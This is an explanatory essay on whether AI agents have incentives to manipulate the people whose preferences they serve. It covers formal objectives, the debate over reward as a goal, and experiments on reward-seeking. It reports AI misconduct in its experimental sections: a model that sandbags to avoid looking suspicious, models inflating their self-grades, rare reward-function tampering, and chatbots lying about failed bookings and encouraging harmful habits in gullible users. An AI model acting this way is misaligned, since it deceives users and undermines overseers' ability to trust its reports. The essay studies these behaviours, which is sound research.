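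Ann's yard shows two weaknesses of the rule. Suppose she now wants a garden, but the agent could steer her towards wanting paving. Doing nothing scores 0 by both her garden wishes and the paving wishes she might come to hold. Steering her and then paving scores −1 by her garden wishes, so it fails. Planting a garden passes, scoring 6 by her garden wishes and 0 by the paving wishes. But paving at once also passes, scoring 0 and 10. Neither of these plans scores higher by both sets of wishes, so the rule lets the agent pave the yard even though Ann wants a garden.

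Now suppose the wrong yard scores −10 instead of 0 under each set of wishes. Neither yard passes, nor does any random choice between them, so the agent has to leave the yard alone. It can't act on Ann's garden wishes because she could come to hold different ones, even if nobody ever steers her.

A unanimous vote can also approve questionable influence. In another example, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. The agent can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of him would rather he drank two units than one, so the rule allows the agent to do this. His extra anxiety doesn't count against the plan, because each version compares the two amounts of water with its own level of anxiety held fixed.

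Carroll and colleagues labelled each objective's behaviour in five examples as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess. They did not label the behaviour of ParetoUD or constrained real-time reward undesirable in any example. The objection to these two objectives is therefore that they give up too much good influence, and it is strongest where influence is the purpose of the system, as in teaching. Someone who cares above all about avoiding manipulation might accept that loss.

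### How far ahead the agent looks

An agent maximizing real-time reward converts Bob only if the task lasts at least three steps, so designers might try to prevent manipulation by shortening the horizon, the number of steps over which the agent plans. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether this works. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon. It lets the agent learn forms of influence that take many steps. It also gives the agent more time to recover the reward it gives up to influence someone, as with Bob. But it can make the agent account for later losses caused by influence, which discourages influence.

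A result about the repayment effect has been proved for a simple class of problems in which nothing is random, the person has two possible states of mind, and a change from the original one is permanent. If the agent can get a higher long-run average reward after the change than is possible without it, real-time reward favours the change once the horizon is long enough.

Clickbait is an example of delayed harm. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less. A system that plans one step ahead shows the headline, while one that plans further ahead mostly avoids it. YouTube tried longer planning horizons partly for this reason. But planning further ahead might also let a system discover how to make its users addicted, which takes more steps than getting them to click on a misleading headline.

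In one constructed example, influencing a person scores −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, dropping by 1 each step, while doing nothing scores 1 per step. Over five steps, influence totals 4 and doing nothing totals 5. Over six steps, influence leads 10 to 6, and it stays ahead up to fifteen steps, where the totals are 19 and 15. From sixteen steps on, doing nothing scores higher. So a designer can't assume that an agent that behaves well with short and very long horizons also behaves well in between.

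It may also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose a video service chooses only the next video, but bases that choice on a prediction of how long the whole session will last. Developers then retrain the predictor on the resulting sessions, deploy it, and repeat. If the predictions are accurate enough, this process approaches the policy that makes sessions longest, even if that policy works partly by changing what the viewer likes.

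### The same numbers in a different story

Even if designers accept the caution of the last objectives, Bob's case raises a more general difficulty. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then rates being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, even for times when she is tired.

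These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the actions affect Diana's state of mind in the same way as his, so the two problems differ only in the names of their parts. An objective that depends only on the states, actions, probabilities and scores must therefore treat Bob and Diana alike. If we think the system should leave Bob alone and the trainer should nudge Diana, no such objective gives the right answer in both cases.

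An agent that maximizes real-time reward, for instance, converts Bob and nudges Diana, while one that follows ParetoUD influences neither. Designers could write a separate objective for each case, but a general assistant would meet too many situations for that, and it would need to know which situation it was in.

The argument depends on our judging the two cases differently. But we might think that the trainer should respect what Diana wants when she is tired, and Carroll and colleagues admit that a nudge could be paternalistic. A critic could also object that the model omits important facts. Bob's new beliefs are presumably false, and Diana may have hired the trainer because she knows what she is like when she is tired. If the model included such facts, the two problems would no longer be identical. Carroll and colleagues reply that designers would struggle to include everything relevant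 and to get people to express it as scores. These practical difficulties don't rule out a better model in theory.

As they acknowledge, their model lets Bob score what happens to him but not the change from one state of mind to another. He can't say that he would accept being persuaded by good evidence but not by a feed chosen to convert him. An objective that used such preferences might distinguish his case from Diana's, but it would also have to specify whether converted Bob's opinion of his conversion counts.

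### Choosing for a self that will change

People face the same difficulty. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes spending a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. His current values might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour having the child. His solution, set out earlier in the book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, is to treat a person as a collection of past, present and future selves and to choose by a weighted average of those selves' utilities.

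Let w be the weight on Bob's natural values and 1 − w the weight on his converted ones. Doing nothing scores 10w − 100(1 − w) per step, and showing him the conspiracy theories scores −100w + 100(1 − w). The system leaves him alone if w is more than about 0.65. With fixed weights, the mixture is a single reward function, so it counts as a privileged reward, and the designers choose θ* by choosing w.

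Lock-in returns if the weights depend on who Bob currently is. For example, if his current self always gets a weight of 0.7, the system leaves natural Bob alone but keeps showing conspiracy theories to converted Bob. Carroll and colleagues worry more generally that plans could become inconsistent if people reassess the weights at each decision. They also ask whether Bob's utilities can be separated from his weights, since his horror at becoming a conspiracy theorist may already express how little he wants that future self to count.

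Other philosophers doubt that a rational answer exists. Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that some big decisions change the standard by which a person would judge them. Parfit held that nobody can evaluate a life from outside time, because every evaluation comes from some moment within it. If they are right, an agent that serves Ann can't escape the problem by reasoning better than she does.

Some researchers have studied the more practical question of when it is legitimate to nudge people. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made them better off. Converting Bob would pass that test. Pettigrew proposed that the person should agree to the nudge both before and after it, which rules out converting Bob but also rules out nudging Diana. The unanimity condition in ParetoUD extends his test to every state of mind a person could reach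 over many steps.

Research on adaptive preferences casts doubt on the assumption that doing nothing is a neutral baseline. In the 1980s, Jon Elster examined how people may come to want less because they can't get more, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes are sour. If Ann has come to want an empty yard because of years of disappointment, an agent that preserves the natural development of her values will also preserve her resignation. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe feminist and critical race scholarship that makes the same point about whole societies, where inequality shapes what people want from work, care and risk. Under ParetoUD, a resigned self can also veto help that it has learned not to want.

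### How general the result is

Carroll and colleagues show that eight objectives fail in small examples where the agent knows every possible reward function and how the person will change. Real designers would know less, so their task would be harder. The paper doesn't prove that every objective must fail. Its argument from Bob and Diana covers many more than these eight, but it applies only to objectives that don't depend on what the numbers stand for, and it holds only if the two cases should be treated differently.

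Some related results are actual impossibility theorems, but they concern a different question. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that no reward model can represent preferences that run in a circle, as when one majority prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. It compares this with Arrow's theorem, by which no rule for combining people's preferences over three or more options can meet certain fairness conditions. Bob's case is different even if we treat his possible selves as voters. Natural Bob and converted Bob each have consistent preferences, and an ordinary electoral rule takes the voters as given, whereas Bob's system determines which Bob will be the voter.

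In the most direct extension of this work, Kanwal and Tran propose that AI systems regulate how people's preferences develop instead of satisfying the preferences of any one moment. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and values, all of which can change and conflict. Diana's reluctance to exercise, for example, might be a short-term want that conflicts with a commitment to her health, which would distinguish her from Bob. They consider a course of development good if it is coherent and well informed, it limits manipulation, and the person endorses it on reflection. These conditions give designers more guidance than a single score, but manipulation and endorsement on reflection are the two ideas that were hardest to define for Ann. Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that asking people what they want helps to create the answer, so an agent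 may change Ann's wishes merely by asking whether she would prefer a garden or paving.

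## Do trained AI systems behave as the theory assumes?

The agents in the theory predict where each plan leads and choose the plan that scores best. Developers train neural networks by rewarding some of their outputs, rather than writing such agents by hand. Alex Turner argues that this training doesn't have to produce an agent that wants reward. He thinks the easy and hard problems of wireheading both come from a misunderstanding of reinforcement learning.

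### What reward does to an agent

Reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", as Turner put it in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods, shows what he means. When a network takes action a in situation s and receives reward r, the method changes the network's parameters by

step size × (r − b) × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to that action, b is an average of recent rewards, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which moving the parameters makes the action more likely. The reward affects how far the parameters move, but the network doesn't need to observe or represent it.

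If an agent gets a reward for picking up trash, the update strengthens whatever computations led it to notice the trash and put it away. The agent may end up wanting tidy rooms. An agent trained on Ann's ratings might come to care about good gardens, doing what she asks, or ratings, and the training method alone doesn't determine which. Turner concluded that trained agents will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* endorses a narrower version of that conclusion.

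Turner told Demski that alignment researchers were treating human judgement as a black box that the agent's goal refers to, when they could get good values into the agent's own thinking. He was confident that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, could do this if developers used it skilfully. He thought they should ask which sequence of rewards would strengthen the values they want.

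Demski partly agreed. He accepted that it is not true by definition that RL agents seek control of their reward, and that anyone who says it is gives a false explanation of why wireheading is a concern. His own worry, which the bridge-building example illustrates, was that feedback can't penalise an agent for modelling the feedback process.

He also thought designers needed a theory of both what to teach and how to teach it. Without a theory of what to teach, they might show an agent examples of tampering with its reward circuit, punish those, and think they had dealt with wireheading, even though the agent could still learn to manipulate people.

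Turner answered that when rewards come may matter more than what they are given for. Suppose an agent learns to value diamonds before it knows anything about its training. By the time it finds out about reward, it already gets plenty by making diamonds, so r − b in the formula above is close to zero. Training then has little left to strengthen, and a separate desire for reward may never develop. Turner didn't claim this rebuttal was conclusive, but he rejected the idea that an agent chooses between hypotheses about where its reward comes from, because an update strengthens the thinking that led to a rewarded action whether or not that thinking predicts reward.

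Demski doubted, with low confidence, that the order of training examples matters much in deep networks. Some mathematical work suggests that training moves a network's parameters only a short way, through a region where the training error is nearly linear. Each example would then push the parameters in about the same direction whenever it arrived, so changing the order would make little difference to where they end up.

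Turner thought this argument proved too much, because if an agent valued diamonds and found out about its training process, it could set its own learning rate to zero, and no later reward would change it. Demski granted that his picture might fit language models better than RL agents, and that designers might avoid some failures by fixing certain values early. But he had trouble imagining powerful ways to do this.

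Such an agent would protect bad values as firmly as good ones. The order he wants is also hard to arrange in a language model, because the model learns about rewards and graders from ordinary text before any reinforcement learning begins.

Another reply is that a training method that doesn't represent reward as a goal can still produce a network that does. *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a network trained with REINFORCE that changes its choice after five failures, as if it were calculating whether the rewarded choice had switched. Suppose a switch has a one-in-a-thousand chance and makes failure four times as likely. Five failures then multiply the odds of a switch by 4⁵ = 1,024, just enough to make it more likely than not. A network that does this calculation has a model of its environment and uses it to get more reward, although nobody programmed it to.

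### Byrnes on agents that learn from experience

Steven Byrnes expects powerful AI to come from reinforcement learning rather than from language models. He agrees with Turner that an agent's goal can differ from its reward, but he finds this alarming. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) criticises a proposal by the reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton. They suggest agents that learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurements of the world. For a user who wants to get fit, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the combination would change over time based on the user's satisfaction.

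Byrnes looks for ways an agent could score well without helping. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. If satisfaction counts toward the score, the agent could force the user to report satisfaction. It could also modify the user to be satisfied more easily, which is the hard problem of wireheading.

Silver has suggested that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and change its behavior. Byrnes replies that someone still has to write a reward function for well-being, and an agent can also manipulate signals of distress. Adjusting the combination of reward signals doesn't help if every available combination rewards something dangerous.

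In the agents Byrnes has in mind, a learned value function evaluates plans in advance, and reward corrects that function only after the agent has acted, so the two can differ. Many people avoid addictive drugs even though their brains would reward taking them, and some addicts take medication that changes how rewarding a drug feels. Turner's diamond-making agent would similarly protect its values from later rewards. But designers would find such an agent hard to predict, and if it planned to escape their control, reward would correct its value function too late to stop it.

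Byrnes thinks some reward function could probably make an agent care about people for their own sake, which is close to what Turner wants, but he says nobody knows what that function is. He argues that agents without it would be callous, based on reasoning about how reward-based algorithms work rather than on experiments with powerful ones.

### Exploiting a flawed score

Experiments on trained systems cover three kinds of behaviour, which have different implications for the theory.

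| Behaviour | A student's version | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed score | studies only what the exam covers | Goodhart's law in general |
| Tampering with the score | changes the recorded mark | the easy problem |
| Influencing the person who gives the score | charms the examiner | the hard problem, if the examiner's values change |

A well-known early result supports Turner. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right. The agent had learned a habit that led to reward, but its goal was not the coin or, as far as anyone could tell, the reward.

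Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether newer systems act on their beliefs about reward. A model that seeks reward is hard to distinguish from one that follows its developers' intentions, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses the two preferences.

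The researchers used saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
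| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding evaluations, models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on style, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little during training, so the models had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents said.

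Højmark and colleagues separately tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results don't affect Turner's point about definitions, but they are evidence against the view that reinforcement learning leaves models indifferent to what earns reward. They don't show that the models want the reward signal itself. By Højmark and colleagues' definition, a model is reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whether it values approval as an end or as a means to something else. A model might also want to complete the task as the grader defines it, but not want to seize the reward even if it could. The percentages come from versions with no safety training, so they don't describe a product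 that anyone could use.

Evidence from released models and their precursors is less controlled. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model exploited the test and tried to mislead anyone who might check the result, but it did not change the scoring rule.

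### Tampering with the score

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave models direct control of their own reward. They first proved when tampering pays. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, a tampering action always yields 1, and no honest action yields more than q on average, where q is less than 1. If the agent discounts each later reward by a factor γ, tampering forever is worth

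1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

An agent that does one honest action and then tampers forever gets at most q + γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 − q less than it would get by tampering from the start. If honest work earns at most 0.8, the agent gives up at least 0.2 in reward with each honest step. The proof describes the best policy for such a reward, and the experiment tested whether training would produce it.

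Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with REINFORCE for 500 rounds. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles. In the control condition, an external measure of accuracy set the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect its reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was its reward.

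When Llama summarised articles in the selfgrade condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Its accuracy in the control condition was about 0.20. On average, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still reached an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can learn both to do the task and to tamper with its grades.

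Models in the honest condition also overrated their summaries, by about 0.55, so control of the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation. Accuracy for summaries meant overlap with a reference text, and a decent summary can score poorly on that measure.

The experiment shows that training strengthens tampering when tampering is easy and brings a high reward. It doesn't show that the models had reward as a goal, because REINFORCE makes any highly rewarded output more likely, including a high grade that the model first gave by chance. The models also had little to discover, like the rats with their levers.

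An earlier study required more initiative from the model. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on tasks it could game in increasingly serious ways, starting with flattery, and then gave it a chance to change its own reward function. The model did this in well under 1 per cent of trials. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues point out that even these rare cases followed training on a carefully designed series of tasks.

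Turner thinks the result supports his view, because the model almost always left a plainly flawed reward function alone. But milder gaming did sometimes lead to tampering, which matters to anyone who wants to rule tampering out. Later work cited by Højmark and colleagues found that training on overt cheating can also make models misbehave in unrelated situations. Developers can reduce this misbehaviour, but not eliminate it, by telling the model during training that the cheating is allowed.

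### Influencing the person who gives the score

Williams and colleagues studied what happens when users supply the reward. They began with a chatbot that already had safety training, let it talk to simulated users, trained it on their positive and negative ratings, and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and took a different form in each setting:

- In conversations resembling therapy, the chatbot encouraged destructive habits that users wanted to keep.
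- When a booking failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded.
- When users were unsure whether to do something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.
- In political conversations, it agreed with whatever view the user seemed to hold, however extreme.

Most users might not reward such behaviour, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users open to this kind of influence. The chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character. It encouraged a bad habit in a user described as gullible and gave sensible advice to one described as independent. The resulting model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

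The remedies were unreliable. Mixing in safety data, even up to three-quarters of the training material, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's test scores. In the booking setting, using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for instance by mentioning the weather. Soares and colleagues had predicted a similar result from penalizing deception.

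The advice setting comes closest to the final-wishes agent in Ann's yard. The chatbot first changed what the user decided to do, which earned it higher ratings later in the conversation. But the researchers had arranged for simulated users to enjoy the harmful choice, which they admit was unrealistic. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot mostly told users what they already wanted to hear. This failed to serve their interests, but it didn't require changing their values.

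The chatbot needn't have planned any of this, since the training method made highly rated answers more common. When the researchers asked one trained model to reason before answering, it usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They warn that such reasoning may not show how the model chose its answer. The theory's account of incentives can therefore predict the behavior that training produces, even when the trained system isn't the calculating agent the theory describes.

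A similar incentive affected ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

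Standard evaluations looked good, and a small trial showed users liked the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

This case involved real people, but several changes happened at once, so nobody can say how much the ratings contributed. It also doesn't show that the model changed what anyone valued. The trial is more relevant to the theory, because the users' approval was part of the evidence for releasing an update that had made the model better at winning approval.

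Other experiments measured how far AI systems can shift people's opinions when instructed to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most cases, a person rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. After coaching that included practice against the AI, the debaters were still about 4 points behind.

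The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it said. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false. A system that chose its claims only for their effect on opinion would be manipulative by Klenk's definition, even if every claim were true.

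In a test with real money, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to an AI raised donations by about 21 pence on average, and talking to a professional canvasser raised them by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The effects of the policy conversations also faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

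The very hard problem assumes that an agent can always manipulate people. These results make it plausible that AI systems can influence people, but the experiments measured opinions on policy after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, not changes in deeper values. An assistant that someone used every day would have many more chances to influence them. Hackenburg and colleagues also told the AI to persuade, so their results concern its ability to do so, not its inclination. Akbulut and colleagues measure the two separately, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India.

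### More capable agents

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase because developers are using more reinforcement learning and models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing or training them. Further training may not remove it, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets as much reward as one with the intended goal.

The danger would also depend on what exactly such a model sought. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes models that want reward over a whole task from models that want only the return on their present action. The two would usually behave alike, but a model concerned with a single action might be less likely to try to take power. (MONA's training method relies on a similar limit.)

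In some of Africa and Ting's tasks, separating the grades a model gave itself from its reward removed most of the inflation in those grades. They doubt this would be enough for a more capable model, which might realize that its grades affect whether people trust or deploy it. It would then have a reason to inflate them even if they never counted as reward.

Byrnes thinks we can learn little from language models about the agents he worries about. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), he argues that language models get most of their abilities, and some ordinary human decency, by imitating human text. An agent that learned mainly from reward would not start with that decency. It might understand what its designers intended and still not adopt their goal. If he is right, the success of RLHF in language models doesn't show that rewards alone could give an agent good values, and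 the rarity of tampering in Denison's experiment isn't very reassuring either.

A closer test of the hard problem would need an agent that can plan far ahead and knows its actions might change what a person wants. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether a longer horizon made manipulation worse. Their main results come from conversations of one or two steps, which leave little time for an agent to accept a low rating now in return for a more easily satisfied user later.

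## Why look for a clean definition rather than add safeguards?

Designers who expect an agent to manipulate people can define its goal so that it gains nothing from manipulating anyone, which is roughly what Demski means by a clean solution. Or they can leave the incentive in place and block or punish the known ways of manipulating people, which is a hack.

In Ann's yard, the final-wishes agent expects 8 from asking her what she wants. It expects 10 from paving after steering her to want it, minus any value lost in steering her. It will therefore use any method of steering that loses less than 2. Designers who penalise the pictures of muddy lawns block one such method but still have to find the rest. The original-wishes agent expects only 5 from steering Ann, even if steering loses nothing, so its designers don't have to penalise any of these methods.

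A clean goal can still be a bad one. An agent that follows a person's original wishes would pave the yard of someone who once wanted it paved but has since come to love gardening. Some proposals are also hard to classify as either clean definitions or added safeguards. Deleting the manipulative pathways from an agent's model removes the gain from manipulation, but designers may still have to list those pathways one at a time.

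### The case against patches

The easy problem is the main precedent for a clean solution, since an agent that judges plans by its present utility function needs no separate defences against tampering. *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes this as a change of perspective that replaces a long series of patches, although Demski adds that designers then start patching again at a higher level, "about more important things". He also admits that he sees no similar change for the hard problem, and the success with the easy problem is only weak evidence that one exists.

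Yudkowsky argues against patches on the grounds that if an agent searches for the best plan and its designers forbid that plan, the next best may be nearly the same plan, changed just enough to escape the ban. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't penalised, then to paying people to administer heroin, and then to an advertising campaign that persuades people to take it voluntarily. The programmers block each plan, and the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it notices that it could alter people's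 brains to produce their own opiates.

The agent keeps choosing plans close to the forbidden one because, as *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out, the banned behaviour probably scored highly, and similar behaviour is likely to do so too.

Arbital's article gives three conditions for this to happen. The agent has to search for plans by their results, the situation has to be too complicated for designers to describe every similar plan, and the designers have to lack an exact definition of what they want. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because anyone can check that no other square has the same effect. Chess is too complicated for such a check, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody needs to patch how it evaluates positions.

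Influence over people probably meets all three conditions when the agent is a capable planner. An agent can change Ann's mind in countless ways, and the available definitions of manipulation are vague or depend on values the agent can change. Arbital concludes that designers should list what an agent may do, rather than what it may not. Forgetting to permit an action makes the agent less useful, whereas forgetting to ban one makes it less safe. But an agent can also misuse an approved method, as in the example of the timed fact.

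A commenter named Paul, presumably Paul Christiano, agreed that maximising a goal with penalties attached was doomed, and he expected most reasonable researchers to avoid it. He concluded more broadly that a system can't safely maximise any explicit goal if what people want can't be defined explicitly. The article's author replied that even approval-directed agents would probably maximise something over a rich set of options once someone worked out their design.

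Christiano's version is also a problem for clean solutions. An agent that maximises a nearly correct definition of non-manipulation will find the cases the definition gets wrong, just as it would find the gaps between penalties. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust patches, but it supports a clean definition only if someone can get it right.

Demski also thinks it is useful to try to write down what we want, even if nobody ever installs the result in an agent, because the attempt can expose failures, such as manipulating people, that training on examples of reward tampering would miss. If designers can't formally model the kind of thing they are trying to teach, he thinks there are probably easy failures that they haven't tried to rule out in training. In a comment on *The Pointers Problem*, he recommends checking each proposal for its own counterpart of wireheading.

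Demski is asking for a model of the kind of thing being taught, not a full statement of its content. A designer could, for example, describe how an agent should treat imperfect feedback without writing down every human value. Teaching can evidently succeed without a definition of the content, since children learn correct English without one, as Demski emphasises.

### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

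Penalties are easy to add and may be enough for an agent that considers few plans, but they become less reliable as the agent considers more. Another kind of safeguard makes the agent stop short of the highest-scoring plan.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called her version quantilisation. The designers choose a distribution of actions they trust, such as the actions people would take in the agent's place. The agent ranks these by expected utility and picks at random from the top few per cent. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes such an agent as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

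Suppose we watch 100 contractors deal with clients like Ann. One steers the client, 39 ask what she wants, and 60 lay paving without asking. The final-wishes agent scores these actions 9, 8 and 5, but its measure leaves out the harm done by steering, which we set at 100. The table compares agents that each copy a contractor chosen at random from a different part of the ranking.

| The agent copies one of | Chance that it steers Ann | Score by its own measure | Score with the harm included |
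|---|---|---|---|
| all 100 (imitation) | 1% | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| the top 40 | 2.5% | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| the top 10 | 10% | 8.1 | −1.9 |
| the top 1 (maximising) | 100% | 9.0 | −91.0 |

An agent that draws from the top fraction q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so the expected harm grows by a factor of at most 1/q. The contractors do 1 unit of harm on average, so an agent that copies one of the top 10 does at most 10 units on average. Taylor proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee of this type.

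Unlike a penalty, this limit doesn't weaken when the agent discovers a new way to steer people. If none of the contractors would use that method, the agent won't either. One objection to agents that settle for a good enough result is that they might build a maximiser to do their work. Quantilisation helps with this too, because few contractors would build one, so a quantiliser seldom will.

But the agent still ranks steering first, and only the random draw keeps it from steering Ann every time. The protection depends on manipulation being rare in the trusted distribution. If the designers had copied salespeople, 30 of whom steered their clients, an agent that drew from the top 10 would always steer. The risk also adds up over separate jobs, so an agent with a 10 per cent chance of steering each client has about a 65 per cent chance of steering at least one in ten jobs. According to MIRI,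 Taylor herself found that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games.

A quantiliser is also limited in what it can achieve. If only one human plan in a million would cure a disease, it has to draw from roughly the top millionth to have a good chance of finding that plan. The guarantee then allows up to a million times the harm that people would cause. This limit on harm would still hold for a far more capable agent, but designers who wanted to use that capability would have to relax it.

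Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, pointed out that the guarantee allows the agent's measure to omit any amount of harm but assumes that it omits only a limited amount of benefit. If both can be unlimited, only plain imitation keeps its guarantee. For example, the contractors' average could look harmless because hidden benefits from the 60 who pave offset a disaster caused by the one who steers. A quantiliser that drew from the top 40 would lose those benefits and make the disaster more likely.

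Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and an ordinary RL agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilisers, which learned from human demonstrations, did better than the RL agents on all three tasks by the true measure. They clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task but did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee.

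### Learning which plans to trust

Designers may not know which distribution to trust, so Demski suggested that the agent learn one from people. But learning is itself a search, and the agent might settle on a distribution that only looks safe. Demski would therefore quantilise that search too, which requires another trusted distribution, and so on through every level. To make this manageable, the agent would learn one idea for all the levels, something like a person's sense that a way of doing things isn't fishy. It would start by asking people questions and hardly optimising.

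This recursive version seemed fairly hopeless to Demski, but he was interested in how it would turn out. He mainly worried that people couldn't give useful feedback even a few levels up. Ann can judge a plan for her yard, but she would struggle to judge a distribution over distributions of plans.

Demski raised more doubts in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, including that risk could accumulate over rounds. Suppose the first distribution leads to catastrophe once in 10,000 draws, and each round draws from the top tenth of what the previous round produced. The upper limit on the risk rises to 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 100, then 1 in 10, and after the fourth round there is no limit. Demski hoped that each round might also get better at recognising catastrophes. If the first round had a 1 per cent risk and each later round had half the risk of the one before, the total would stay below 2 per cent. But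 systems produced by earlier rounds would estimate that risk, so one bad estimate could ruin every later round.

In the comments, a reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter disagreed that a method has to work for arbitrarily capable systems. He preferred one that works for now, as long as people can notice when it stops working and fix it. For instance, an AI could return to a safe routine whenever it encounters a situation that isn't on an approved list, and people could extend the list over time. If such a method worked for systems well beyond human ability, those systems could help design the next ones.

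Demski replied that a system only slightly smarter than any human could do great damage if its values were somewhat wrong. It might gradually shift what people value, or influence the direction of safety research. He compared it to an author who is only slightly better than every other author but has vastly more influence. His reply is especially strong when the failure is manipulation, because the system may already have influenced the people who are supposed to notice the failure.

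### Settling for acceptable help

Carroll and colleagues hope that designers can do without a perfect definition. They remain cautiously optimistic, even though each of the eight objectives they examined had serious faults, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. A friend who knew that Ann was undecided might remind her that she spends her summers abroad, but probably wouldn't wait until she was exhausted to mention the weeding. Carroll and colleagues also note that people live with impossibility results in other fields, as when countries hold elections despite Arrow's theorem.

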